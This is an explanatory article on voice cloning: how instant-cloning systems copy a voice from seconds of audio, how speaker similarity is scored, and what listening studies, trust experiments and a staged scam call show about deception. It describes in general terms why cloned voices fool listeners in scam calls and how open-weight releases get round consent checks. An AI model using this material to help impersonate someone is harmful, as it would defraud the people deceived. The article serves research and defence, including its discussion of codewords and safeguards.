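# Why cloned voices deceive listeners, and which speech-model safeguards hold up

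## How a voice is cloned and what a listener has to judge

A voice clone is computer-generated speech made to sound like a particular real person. Making one requires a reference recording, which is a sample of that person talking, and the text for the clone to speak, which the person need never have said. Companies sell the technique for dubbing, games, virtual assistants and accessibility tools, and scammers use it to impersonate people their victims trust.

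The earliest voice-cloning systems stitched together pieces of one speaker's recordings, so every new voice needed a large new database (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026, *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*). Neural networks reduced the amount of speech needed, but engineers still had to train the network further on each new speaker and store a separate copy of it. Around 2018, researchers avoided both steps by computing a compact description of a voice from a few seconds of audio and feeding it to a single network that had already learned from many speakers. Current instant-cloning services use this method or a close variant.

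### From a few seconds of speech to a new sentence

*Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes the design of a recent voice-cloning system from the French company Mistral. It uses a codec, software that compresses audio into a short code and can rebuild the audio from it. The system clones a voice in four steps.

1. The codec cuts the reference recording, which can last from 3 to 30 seconds, into 12.5 frames per second and turns each frame into 37 whole numbers, called tokens. One token mostly carries what the speaker is saying, and the other 36 carry how it sounds. Ten seconds of speech become 125 frames, or 4,625 tokens, which fit into less than three kilobytes.
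2. The system places the typed text, also in the form of tokens, after the tokens of the reference recording. The whole sequence goes into a network of the kind that powers chatbots.
3. The network predicts the content token of the next frame of speech from everything that precedes it. A smaller network then fills in the 36 sound tokens, starting from random noise and adjusting it in eight steps. The finished frame joins the sequence and the cycle repeats, until the network produces a marker for the end of the audio.
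4. The codec converts the new tokens into sound.

The new speech matches the reference voice because of how Mistral trained the network. Each training example held a reference clip, the text of a second clip of the same voice, and the second clip as the target. To predict the target well, the network had to copy the voice from the reference. After enough examples, it could do this for voices that were not in the training data. Cloning a new person's voice therefore changes none of the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets), because the reference recording is an input, like the text.

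The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), by Hu, Zhu, He and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a system that can take in a voice in two ways. A user can supply a recording with its transcript, much as with Mistral's system, and this better preserves the rhythm and melody of the original. Or a separate encoder can reduce the recording to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents who is speaking, and the generator works from that list.

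Encoding a voice and generating speech from it can be done separately, and commercial services often keep the encoded voice for customers to reuse. Microsoft's Azure cloud service stores a speaker's characteristics under a profile ID, and Google Cloud's *Chirp 3: Instant Custom Voice* gives customers a "cloning key", a string of text that represents the voice data. The French laboratory Kyutai published a speech generator but withheld the model that encodes new voices, so that people could not clone a voice without consent.

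Instant cloning skips the retraining, so the quality of a clone depends partly on whose voice it is. ElevenLabs, a large seller of synthetic voices, describes its instant clones as an "educated guess" based on what the model learned from other speakers. The guess is worst for very distinctive voices and for accents that were rare in the training data. For those, the company recommends a slower product that trains a dedicated model on 30 to 180 minutes of speech, usually over three to six hours. Cartesia, a rival, gives much the same advice.

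The clone also copies more than the voice. According to ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* guide, the system reproduces breathing, inflection, background noise and mouth clicks. Cartesia warns that a cheerful sample produces a voice that always sounds cheerful, and Google Cloud warns that a blurry recording produces blurry output.

According to Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026), the company's newest voice model can clone a voice instantly from a clip of 5 to 60 seconds, with no further training. OpenAI's and xAI's systems also accept short clips. The table gives the makers' own figures.

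| Maker and system | Reference recording |
|---|---|
| Mistral, *Voxtral TTS* | 3 to 30 seconds |
| Alibaba, *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* | 3 seconds |
| Microsoft, MAI-Voice-2 | 5 to 60 seconds |
| Microsoft, Azure personal voice | 5 to 90 seconds |
| OpenAI, custom voices for GPT-Live | 10 to 60 seconds, with at least 5 of actual speech |
| Google Cloud, Chirp 3 | up to 10 seconds |
| Kyutai, Kyutai TTS | 10 seconds |
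| Cartesia, instant clone | 10 seconds; up to 60 helps with accent on Sonic 3.6 and newer |
| ElevenLabs, instant clone | at least 10 seconds; 1 to 2 minutes recommended |
| xAI, custom voices | up to 120 seconds |

Makers of voice-cloning models who state a minimum recording length put it between 3 and 10 seconds, so a voicemail greeting can be long enough. ElevenLabs finds that recordings longer than two or three minutes improve the clone little and sometimes make it less stable.

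### Speaker embeddings and similarity scores

A speaker embedding is usually a list of a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the model that computes it to give similar lists for two recordings of one person and dissimilar lists for recordings of different people. The individual numbers need not correspond to anything a listener could name, such as pitch or accent, because only the similarity between whole lists matters.

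The usual measure of closeness, the similarity score, is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows in space:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and |a| is the length of arrow a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means they point in unrelated directions.

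Suppose an embedding had only three entries, and a reference recording gives (2, 1, 2), a clone gives (2, 2, 1) and a stranger's recording gives (−1, 2, 2). Each has length 3, since its squares add up to 9. To score two recordings, the software multiplies their matching entries, adds the products and divides by the product of the two lengths, which is 9 here. The reference and the clone score (4 + 2 + 2)/9, or 0.89, while the reference and the stranger score (−2 + 2 + 4)/9, or 0.44. Software with a threshold of 0.7 would accept the clone as the speaker and reject the stranger. Automatically checking whether a recording comes from a claimed person is called speaker verification.

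Scores for real clones are lower than 0.89. Hu and colleagues measured averages between 0.70 and 0.83 for their own models across ten languages, and between 0.54 and 0.74 for a commercial ElevenLabs model. These figures come from a developer testing its own models against a competitor's. A score of 0.8 is also hard to interpret by itself, because each embedding model has its own scale. A recording can lose similarity without any cloning. When the same team compressed real speech with various codecs and rebuilt it, the scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.95.

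Speaker-similarity scores also need careful reading because developers train models to raise them. Mistral, for example, put its model through an extra round of training partly for this purpose. A high score then shows that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence of what a person would hear.

### Two questions about one recording

Someone who hears a cloned voice may have to judge identity (whether this is the same person) or authenticity (whether this is a human recording or synthetic speech). The two judgments are easy to confuse because a perfect clone would deceive the listener on both, but real clones are imperfect and can succeed on one while failing on the other.

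A parody clip of a politician might have a faint metallic buzz. Every listener recognizes the voice, but none believes that the politician recorded the clip. Another clone might sound entirely human but like the wrong person, perhaps a cousin of the target. Nobody suspects a machine, but a close friend would not accept the voice as the target's.

Listeners often match a cloned voice to the real speaker but have trouble telling whether a voice is AI-generated. Sun and colleagues report a study by Barrington and colleagues (2025) in which participants judged clones from a commercial system to have the same identity as the real speaker about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing if half the voices were real.

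Clones did less well on identity in a larger study, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026). Listeners heard pairs of recordings from 100 public figures and judged whether both came from the same speaker. When one recording was a clone of the other's speaker, they answered "different" 41% of the time. They also answered "different" for 31% of pairs of real recordings of one speaker, because people sound different from one occasion to the next. Cloning therefore accounts for about 10 of the 41 percentage points.

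Developers often test which clone listeners prefer. In Mistral's blind comparison of clones, human raters preferred Voxtral TTS to an ElevenLabs model in 68.4% of cases. This is evidence about which clone sounds better, but a rater could prefer a clone while knowing it was synthetic, or without finding it much like the target speaker.

The same distinction applies to machines. Speaker verification checks whose voice it is, so a good clone should pass. Tang and Groh expect that a bank's voice check would probably accept clones that human listeners would hear as someone else.

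### Ability, leaning and error rates

A listener's percentage of correct answers can mislead because it reflects both how well they can tell recordings apart and how much they favor one answer, so psychologists measure the two separately.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures the ability. Suppose a listener hears 100 clones and 100 human recordings and has to pick out the synthetic ones. She answers "synthetic" to 69 of the clones, a hit rate of 0.69, and to 31 of the human recordings, a false-alarm rate of 0.31. The formula is

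d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.5 sits at zero, 0.69 at about +0.5 and 0.31 at about −0.5. Her d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5), or about 1. A listener who answers "synthetic" equally often to clones and to humans has a d′ of zero and is guessing.

The response criterion measures how far a listener leans towards one answer. The usual formula is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which comes to zero for the listener above. A man who has just read about voice scams might flag 84 of the clones but also 50 of the human recordings. His z values would be about +1 and 0, so his d′ would again be about 1, but his criterion would be −0.5, which means he leans towards "synthetic". He tells clones from human voices no better than the first listener. He catches more clones,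 84 against 69, because he is more suspicious, and he also raises 19 more false alarms. Counting only the clones caught would therefore overrate his ear.

The same calculation works for identity judgments if we count "same" answers. In Tang and Groh's data, listeners answered "same" to 69% of real pairs from one speaker and 26% of real pairs from two speakers, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. When the second recording was a clone, the rates were 59% and 27%, and d′ drops to about 0.8. These values pool the answers of many listeners, so they describe the group, not individual listeners. To calculate d′ from Barrington's 80%, we would also need to know how often participants answered "same" when the voices belonged to different people.

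The accuracy of speaker-verification software is commonly summarized by its equal error rate. Raising the software's threshold for accepting a match reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong rejections, and the equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equally common. Suppose an engineer tests a system on 1,000 pairs of recordings from the same speaker and 1,000 pairs from different speakers. At a threshold of 0.6, the system wrongly accepts 90 of the different-speaker pairs and wrongly rejects 10 of the same-speaker pairs. At 0.8, it wrongly accepts 10 and wrongly rejects 120. At 0.7, both counts are 40, so the equal error rate is 4%. Researchers use the same measure for software that distinguishes human from synthetic speech.

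The equal error rate is convenient for ranking systems, but a bank worried about fraud would choose a stricter threshold than 0.7 and accept that it will reject more customers. A low equal error rate on real speakers also does not mean that a model's scores match listeners' judgments. The four most accurate speaker models that Tang and Groh examined had equal error rates below 2%, but the scores of another model, with a rate of 12%, matched those judgments just as well.

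### Four safeguards and the open-weight release

Makers and researchers have four main technical safeguards against unwanted clones:

- A consent check is a step that must show that the speaker agrees before a system clones their voice.
- A similarity limit is a rule that blocks generated speech if it sounds too much like a protected voice, or too little like an approved one.
- A watermark is an inaudible signal that a system adds to generated audio so that software can recognise it later.
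- A detector is software that classifies a recording as human or synthetic from the audio alone.

Consent checks vary widely in strictness. OpenAI requires a recording of the speaker reading a set consent phrase, and rejects the request if the voice in that recording does not match the voice in the sample. For an instant clone, ElevenLabs has the user confirm that they have the right and the consent to clone the voice.

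A company that runs its model on its own servers can require a consent check before every request and watermark every output. An open-weight release, which publishes the model's parameters, removes that control because anyone can then run and alter the model on their own machines. Mistral has released the weights of Voxtral TTS under a licence that bars commercial use, and the Qwen team has released Qwen3-TTS under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Both systems can clone a voice from three seconds of speech.

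## Trust ratings and staged calls: how a voice wins belief

A scam caller who sounds like the right person still has to get the listener to do something, such as send money or read out a password. Whether the listener does so depends partly on how trustworthy the voice sounds, which is separate from whose voice it is or whether a machine produced it. Most of the evidence on trust comes from studies in which people hear a clip and rate how trustworthy the speaker sounds. A few researchers have let people risk small sums of money on a voice, and one team staged a scam call.

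### Impressions from a single word

McAleer, Todorov and Belin (2014), in *How Do You Say ‘Hello’?*, recorded 64 Scottish speakers reading a passage that included a telephone conversation, then extracted the word "hello" from each recording. Online, 320 listeners rated these clips, which averaged about 390 milliseconds, on a scale from 1 to 9. Each listener rated only one of ten traits, because someone who has just called a voice warm will find it hard to call it unlikeable. The listeners confirmed afterwards that they had not recognized any of the speakers.

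To measure agreement, the team used Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how consistent a panel's pooled ratings are. Its maximum is 1. Alpha was 0.93 for trustworthiness and 0.88 for dominance, and no trait scored lower than that. Two individual listeners agree much less than these figures suggest, because alpha grows with the size of the panel:

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between any two of them. Twenty-eight people rated trustworthiness, so k = 28, and with α = 0.93 the formula gives an r of about 0.3. Two panels of that size would therefore rank the voices in nearly the same order, but two people chosen at random would often disagree about which of two speakers sounded more trustworthy.

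The ratings of ten traits largely reduced to two underlying scales, which accounted for about 88% of the variation among the voices once the team set aside masculinity and femininity. One scale was close to trustworthiness and likeability, which listeners hardly separated, and the other was close to dominance. Later studies often ask only about trustworthiness and dominance for this reason.

Listeners form some impressions of a voice in less than half a second. In *The Time Course of Person Perception From Voices*, Lavan (2023) had 618 listeners rate the voices of 100 young adults, each holding the vowel "ah". Each listener heard clips of only one length, between 25 and 800 milliseconds. Agreement on dominance, measured by the intraclass correlation (where 1 is perfect), was above 0.81 even at 25 milliseconds. Agreement on trustworthiness rose from 0.64 at 25 milliseconds to 0.78 at 800.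 Gender probably explains some of the speed on dominance, since listeners can tell almost at once whether a speaker is male and tend to rate male voices as more dominant. Among the women's voices alone, agreement on dominance built up gradually, much as it did for trustworthiness.

Neither study checked whether the speakers who sounded trustworthy actually were, so agreement among listeners doesn't show that the listeners were right. Lavan attributes the agreement to shared stereotypes, and McAleer and colleagues describe the impressions as "accurate or not". Even inaccurate impressions can help someone who wants to deceive, because if most of a panel of strangers trusts a voice, the next stranger is somewhat more likely to trust it too.

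The first impression also partly survives hearing more speech. Mahrholz, Belin and McAleer (2018), in *Judgements of a speaker’s personality are correlated across differing content*, found that ratings of a speaker from one word correlate with ratings from a whole sentence. Researchers can also engineer the impression, at least in a small way. In *The sound of trustworthiness*, they changed how trustworthy a recorded "hello" sounded by altering its acoustics, but they tested no other word.

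It is less clear what makes a voice sound trustworthy. *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours* used cheerful and neutral recordings of each phrase in an investment game. The researchers expected that speakers would not know how to sound "more trustworthy" on request, so they asked for cheerful speech on the theory that it would also sound trustworthy. If it does, a cloner can easily use the effect, because a clone copies the mood of its reference recording.

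### Ratings of clones and of voices with no original

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Queen Mary University of London, applied the same two scales to synthetic speech. The researchers started with recordings of 40 people, nearly all of them British or American and none older than 33. They cloned each speaker's voice with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service, using about four minutes of speech per person. With another ElevenLabs tool, which creates voices from descriptions, they generated 40 designed voices that matched the speakers' genders and accents but were not copies of any real person's voice.

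Each voice spoke one sentence from a standard reading passage, and a clone never spoke the same sentence as its original. The team removed noise, silences and breaths from all the recordings, so the human speech was cleaner than usual. They also regenerated any synthetic clip with an obvious flaw.

Fifty listeners in the UK heard the human voices mixed with the designed voices, and another fifty heard the human voices mixed with the clones. Both groups rated trustworthiness and dominance from 0 to 100 before anyone told them that some of the voices were synthetic, so they had no particular reason to be suspicious.

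| Voices | Trustworthiness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Designed voices | 57.9 | 58.1 |
| Human voices, same listeners | 53.8 | 40.4 |
| Clones | 58.9 | 49.4 |
| Human voices, same listeners | 57.1 | 44.0 |

The clones' lead of about two points in trustworthiness could easily be due to chance. The other three differences were statistically significant, but the designed voices' lead in trustworthiness was only 4.1 points. The average trustworthiness of the same 40 human recordings rose almost as much between the two experiments, from 53.8 to 57.1, when the listeners and the accompanying voices changed. The designed voices' lead is probably real, since each listener rated both kinds of voice, but it is hard to believe that a few points on a slider would decide whether someone sends money.

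The gap in dominance is much bigger, nearly 18 points for the designed voices. The experiment does not explain it, but style may be a reason. Companies use such voices for advertisements and audiobooks, and a polished announcer may sound commanding next to a young person reading sentences for a research database.

Listeners rated the designed voices more trustworthy than the human ones, even though they later judged them clearly less human. They could barely tell the clones from human recordings, and trusted them about as much as the people whose voices were copied. A scammer posing as a bank employee the victim has never met would therefore lose little in first impressions by using a synthetic voice.

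Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), as described by Lavan and colleagues, found that listeners rated clones as warmer and more competent than real recordings only when the speaker was a stranger. When the voice was familiar or the listener's own, the ratings depended on how closely the clone seemed to resemble the real voice.

### Voices that resemble the listener's own

People tend to like others who resemble them, a tendency psychologists call similarity attraction. This is easy to test with voices because software can measure how similar a stranger's voice is to the listener's.

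In *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025) used similarity scores from a model they had trained to compute speaker embeddings. They first checked the scores against listeners' judgments of how alike two strangers sounded. The typical listener's judgments correlated with the scores at 0.37, a moderate match.

For the main test, 100 German participants each recorded five sentences. The software then picked 100 real speakers of the participant's own gender, whose voices ranged from very unlike the participant's to very like it, and the participant rated each for likeability and trustworthiness. More similar voices got better ratings. The typical correlation was 0.15 for likeability and 0.16 for trustworthiness, so similarity explains less than 3% of the variation in how one person ranked the voices. The trend was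 smoother when the team averaged everyone's ratings within ten bands of similarity. The fitted curve for trustworthiness rises from about 0.50 in the least similar band to a little over 0.6 in the most similar, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Many listeners may never have noticed the resemblance. When the team asked another group how much each voice sounded like their own, the answers matched the similarity scores only weakly, with a typical correlation of 0.11, and people were generally reluctant to hear a likeness. Average-sounding voices had no clear benefit. All the voices in these experiments belonged to real people, so the results provide little evidence about a near-perfect copy.

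According to the University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* (2026), marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun analyzed more than 7,000 pitches from *Shark Tank*, a television show in which entrepreneurs ask investors for money. She compared voices by timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and volume, and found that entrepreneurs were more persuasive when they sounded like the investor.

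She also studied over 2,000 Kickstarter campaigns. She had no recordings of the backers, so she measured how close each entrepreneur's voice was to the average voice. Campaigns with voices closer to the average raised more, by "hundreds of dollars per contributor" according to the university, which is surprisingly large for a site where many people pledge far less.

The Kickstarter result seems to conflict with Jaggy and colleagues' findings on average voices. One reason may be that nobody assigned the entrepreneurs their voices, so people with average voices may also differ in accent, age or experience, any of which could affect how much they raise. Hyun controlled for gender and pitch, but controlling for everything a voice reveals is difficult. She therefore added four experiments with advertisements, in which participants again put more trust in speakers who sounded like them.

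### Betting on a copy of one's own voice

A more direct test is to clone the listener's own voice. Schanke, Burtch and Ray did this in *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, and then in *Digital Lyrebirds*, using an investment game, which measures trust by what people do with money. The legal scholar Eyal Zamir explains the game's rules in a review for Jotwell.

Each participant called a toll-free number and read a consent statement aloud, which gave the researchers a reference recording. The participant then received $1.25 and could keep it or send all of it to a partner. A partner who received the money could either keep $3.50 and leave the participant with nothing, or accept $2.50 and roll a die, in which case the participant would win $3.50 unless the die showed a 1.

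If the partner rolls, the participant wins $3.50 five times out of six, or about $2.92 on average. Let p be the probability that the partner rolls. Sending the money then pays off on average when

p × 2.92 > 1.25

which means when p is above about 0.43. The partner earns a dollar more by keeping everything, so sending the money is a real act of trust.

Before deciding, participants heard a spoken message from the partner urging them to send the money. Half heard it in a random voice and half in a clone of their own. The researchers also told half of the participants that the partner was an AI agent and the other half that it was another player. Participants who heard their own cloned voice were significantly more likely to send the money, and telling them that the partner was an AI had no detectable effect on this. The researchers attribute the result at least partly to participants feeling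 that the partner was similar to them. The effect grew with the clarity and quality of the audio.

This is stronger evidence than a rating because people gave something up. But the stakes were tiny, and Zamir warns against drawing far-reaching conclusions from one stylized experiment. Participants were told that their partner was a bot, but not that it was imitating their own voice, and he thinks telling them this might have made a difference.

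Hyun suspects that a voice can resemble the listener too closely. In Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), she points out that most people cringe at recordings of themselves, and that the AI voices in her experiments never sounded exactly like the participant. She expects that a closer match could seem creepy, especially if people learn that a company is using it to persuade them. She has not yet observed this "uncanny valley" effect, the unease that people report when something is almost, but not quite, what it imitates.

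The investment game is some evidence against the simplest version of this idea, since a clone of the participant's own voice raised trust, and better audio raised it further. But participants who did not realize whose voice it was had no reason to feel uneasy. The two findings are compatible if people are put off by recognizing the trick rather than by the resemblance itself. Testing that would require telling some participants about the copying.

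### Voices the listener knows

Listeners already have an opinion of a friend or relative, and they might extend it to a clone of that person's voice. *Shark Tank* investors and *Digital Lyrebirds* players did not already know the voices they heard. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) raises the concern that designers could use a familiar voice to make a machine seem to have that person's character, and so draw users into engaging with it against their own interests. Earlier research had not established that listeners reliably transfer such impressions to a cloned voice.

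Familiarity should also make a clone harder to pass off. Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan (2022) found that people identify personally familiar voices very accurately, and that this ability is robust. Lavan and colleagues cite this result as a reason for caution about their own, because listeners who cannot tell a stranger's clone from a human recording might do better with the voice of a partner or close friend. People make many more mistakes with voices they know only slightly.

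Njie, Lavan and McGettigan (2022), in *Talker and accent familiarity yield advantages for voice identity perception*, had people sort clips from the television comedy *Derry Girls* by speaker. Some listeners knew the show, and some were much more used to Northern Irish accents than others. Both kinds of familiarity improved the sorting, but knowing the characters' voices helped more, and more consistently.

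Phone calls are a poor setting for this skill. *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices* summarizes experiments in which people identified famous voices better from longer recordings, and recognized familiar voices less well when researchers filtered the sound or speakers disguised their voices. A telephone line also filters the voice, and a scammer can keep the clip short. Crying or panic gives the listener an innocent explanation for anything that sounds off. The experiments used real voices, so they don't show how much these conditions reduce people's ability to reject a clone of someone they love.

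### A staged scam call

The closest test of the real situation is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), a paper from the New Security Paradigms Workshop. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. The researchers then analyzed the participants' accounts for recurring themes.

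The familiar voice and trusted number were reportedly highly effective at persuading the recipient to do what the caller asked. Both members of the pairs thought the scam would work especially well with a family emergency, such as an arrest or a car accident.

A study like this can show that the deception is possible and, unlike a rating slider, reveal what recipients were thinking, but it cannot show how often such calls succeed. Even if all seven recipients had complied, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 59% to 100%, assuming the seven were typical of the public. But they had volunteered for research, and people who sign up for studies may be more cooperative than the average person who answers the phone.

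The staged calls also don't show how much the voice contributed, because every call paired the cloned voice with the trusted number. None used a stranger's voice from the trusted number, or the cloned voice from an unknown one. The number may do much to convince recipients before anyone speaks. If it matches a saved contact, the phone shows that person's name, and the recipient answers expecting to hear them. Lavan raises the general question of whether such an expectation changes what people hear in a voice, but her experiment did not test it.

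*(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) offers some evidence on caller ID by itself. It describes a test of a "Verified Number" label, which phones can show when the network has confirmed that the number is genuine. The label helped people decide to trust a call, but it did not help them tell whether the caller was trying to scam them. So an on-screen label can raise trust even without a familiar voice. Context can also lower trust. In another test in the paper, people became more cautious when they learned how accurate a scam warning was.

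The effects of the story and its urgency are harder to isolate, because a cloned voice usually comes with a story. In a kidnapping hoax that Nautilus recounts, a man did the talking and played only a short recording of the daughter's panicked voice before her mother wired $5,400. In a call like that, the voice may serve mainly as proof of a claim that has already frightened the listener.

To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary the voice, the phone number and the urgency of the request independently. Two versions of each would make eight kinds of call. The experiment would also need many more people. If 50% of recipients complied with a stranger's voice and 70% with a clone, researchers would need about 90 recipients per voice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would be difficult to run ethically, since it would mean frightening a couple of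 hundred people with fake emergencies.

The only immediate defense that participants in the staged calls could suggest was for families and friends to agree on a codeword that a scammer could not easily guess. With a codeword, the listener does not have to judge whether the voice, the number or the story is genuine.

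## Listening tests: same person or not, human or synthetic

People who use a codeword don't have to judge a voice by ear. Experiments that test how well people judge voices usually leave out the phone call and the story, so listeners just play the clips and choose an answer. In some experiments they decide whether two clips are of the same person, and in others they decide whether a single clip is human or synthetic.

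### Why clones pass 80% of the time in one study and 59% in another

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested both judgments on the same voices. They recorded 220 American speakers, who each answered 32 prompts through a web application, partly by reading sentences aloud and partly by talking freely. ElevenLabs' instant cloning service copied each voice from the speaker's first two answers, and the clone spoke the words of the other answers.

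In the identity test, 304 people each judged 40 pairs of clips. The instructions did not mention that some voices might be synthetic. When a pair combined a real recording with a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time, which the researchers round to 80%. For two real recordings of one speaker, the median was 100%. To make the different-speaker pairs hard, the team matched each speaker with the person whose speaker embedding was closest, but the median listener still answered "same" to only 11% of them. Each listener's percentages are based on few answers, because the 40 pairs covered six kinds of comparison.

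Tang and Groh's listeners accepted clones much less often, in 59% of cases. Their VIPBench experiment was far larger, with 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on 9,800 pairs of recordings. Each pair consisted of a fixed reference recording of one of 100 American public figures and a second recording.

Most of the gap between the two studies probably comes from differences in the recordings. Barrington and colleagues' speakers used one web application throughout, presumably with the same microphone in the same room. Tang and Groh took their clips from YouTube interviews and podcasts, where the room, the microphone and the speaker's mood can all change between recordings. Their listeners answered "same" to 91% of pairs cut from a single recording, close to Barrington's result for real voices, but to only 69% of pairs in which one person was recorded on different occasions.

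This problem also affects the clones. Tang and Groh made each clone from the second recording and compared it with the reference, so the difference between the two occasions was present before cloning. Cloning itself therefore accounts for only about 10 points of the shortfall. The table converts these rates to sensitivity. In each row, the other speaker matches the reference speaker in gender, age bracket and accent group.

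| Recording compared with the reference | "Same" if it was the same speaker | "Same" if it was another speaker | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% | 26% | 2.0 |
| Real recording from another occasion | 69% | 26% | 1.1 |
| Clone | 59% | 27% | 0.8 |

A change of occasion costs listeners nearly three times as much sensitivity as cloning does.

Barrington and colleagues' listeners found the task easier. Their median rate of "same" answers was about 4% when a real voice was paired with a clone of somebody else and 83% when the clone matched, which gives a d′ of roughly 2.8. (The figure is rough because it combines medians.) But cloning seems to have reduced "same" answers more in their study. Their statistical model puts the odds of a "same" answer for a clone at about 0.37 times the odds for a real recording, while the VIPBench rates give a ratio of about 0.65.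 By that measure, their clones fell further short of real voices than VIPBench's did, even though they passed more often (80% of the time, against 59%).

The studies also used different cloning systems, ElevenLabs' instant cloning in one and Cartesia's Sonic 3 in the other. Nobody has run both through the same test, so the software may explain some of the gap. Tang and Groh tried a second system, CosyVoice 2, but on only 60 pairs from 10 speakers. Clip length is unlikely to explain the gap, because VIPBench clips were longer, averaging 11.6 seconds against 5.4, and in Barrington's data listeners answered "same" more often for longer clips.

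The speakers' fame can't explain much of this either. Barrington's speakers were members of the public whom the listeners had no reason to know. Tang and Groh's were celebrities, but when listeners were asked after each pair to name the first speaker from four options or answer "I don't know", they failed to pick the right name in 78% of trials. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses.

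Clones varied widely around the VIPBench average. For 26% of the 400 pairs that matched a clone with its own source, most listeners answered "different", and for another 16% they were evenly split. Some clones convinced everyone who heard them and others convinced nobody, although with about ten judgments per pair, chance alone would produce a few such extremes.

Tang and Groh also blended cloned voices, mixing the reference speaker's with another public figure's. Listeners answered "same" 24% of the time when the reference speaker made up a tenth of the mix or less, 37% when the mix was about even, 50% when the reference speaker made up more than nine-tenths, and 55% for the unmixed clone. Because there was no obvious point at which the voice stopped being one person's, it is hard to choose a similarity limit.

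### Telling clones from human recordings

For the authenticity test, Barrington and colleagues recruited another 300 people, who heard one clip at a time and classified it as real or AI-generated. Half the clips were clones. The researchers first played the listeners two examples of each kind and warned them in the instructions that synthetic voices might sound very human.

Listeners were right about 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones. For detecting clones, that is a hit rate of 0.61 and a false-alarm rate of 0.33, so d′ is about 0.7. On the clones, 21% of listeners did no better than guessing.

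A d′ of 0.7 is of little use on the phone. These listeners called 60.8% of clones synthetic, but also 32.6% of real voices, a ratio of 1.9. Suppose a woman can tell them apart equally well, and one in 1,000 calls that seem to come from her family is a clone. If a call sounds synthetic to her, the chance that it is a clone rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000. She would also suspect about a third of the genuine calls.

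Listeners in Lavan and colleagues' Queen Mary study were even worse at telling human voices from AI ones. After rating the voices for trustworthiness and dominance, they were told that some were AI-generated and asked to sort them into human and AI. A third group of 50 sorted all three kinds of voice mixed together.

| Voices in the experiment | Human recordings called human | Clones called human | Designed voices called human |
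|---|---|---|---|
| Human and designed | 81% | – | 41% |
| Human and clones | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

In the experiment with only human voices and clones, the average d′ was 0.10, not significantly different from zero. In the mixed experiment it was 0.13, which was barely significant. Listeners could usually pick out the designed voices, which copy nobody, with an average d′ of 1.30 in the first experiment.

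The 41% for designed voices and the 62% for human recordings are not directly comparable, so the d′ of about 0.5 they would give is not a sound estimate. They come from different experiments, and the listeners who produced the 62% never heard the designed voices. For the mixed experiment, the paper reports a d′ of 2.93 for designed voices, which does not fit the rates in the table. Those rates, 72% and 39%, give only about 0.9, and averaging over individual listeners is unlikely to account for so large a difference.

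All three experiments used the same 40 human recordings, but listeners called them human from 62% to 81% of the time. Lavan and colleagues suggest that listeners doubt real voices more when they hear them alongside good clones than alongside obviously artificial voices. A percentage for "real voices recognized" therefore means little without knowing which fakes the listeners also heard.

These listeners may have done worse than Barrington's, whose d′ was about 0.7, because of how the clips were prepared. Lavan and colleagues cleaned up every clip, discarded flawed synthetic ones, and gave the cloning software far more of each speaker's voice than the two answers Barrington's team supplied. Discarding flawed clips is realistic, since a scammer can do the same, but a real caller's voice comes with breaths and room sound.

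### Better fakes or more suspicious listeners

The largest test of whether listeners can tell human speech from synthetic speech is an online game. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players on speech from 138 systems, which include ordinary text-to-speech as well as voice cloning. Players heard a clip, answered "real" or "fake" and immediately learned whether they were right. An earlier version, run in 2021 with 472 players and 13 systems, allows a comparison over time.

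Players spotted 72.9% of the fakes in 2021 and 71.2% in 2026, while their accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but have become more distrustful of real speech.

Signal detection analysis suggests instead that the players got worse at telling real speech from fake, and that their extra suspicion hid this in the figure for fakes, because a more suspicious listener catches more of them. The 2021 rates give a d′ of about 1.2 with no bias. The 2026 rates give a d′ of about 0.9 and a criterion of −0.1, a slight bias towards "fake". With a d′ of 0.9 and no bias, the players would have been right about 68% of the time on both kinds of clip. So of the 8.6 points lost on real speech, about 5 come from reduced ability and 3.6 from suspicion.

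The suspicion may not reflect a change in public attitudes either. The 2026 players heard better fakes than the 2021 players, and the Queen Mary results show that good fakes make real recordings sound less real within a single session. People who choose to play a game about deepfakes also expect to hear some. To find out whether trust in ordinary recordings has eroded, researchers would have to play the same clips to comparable listeners several years apart.

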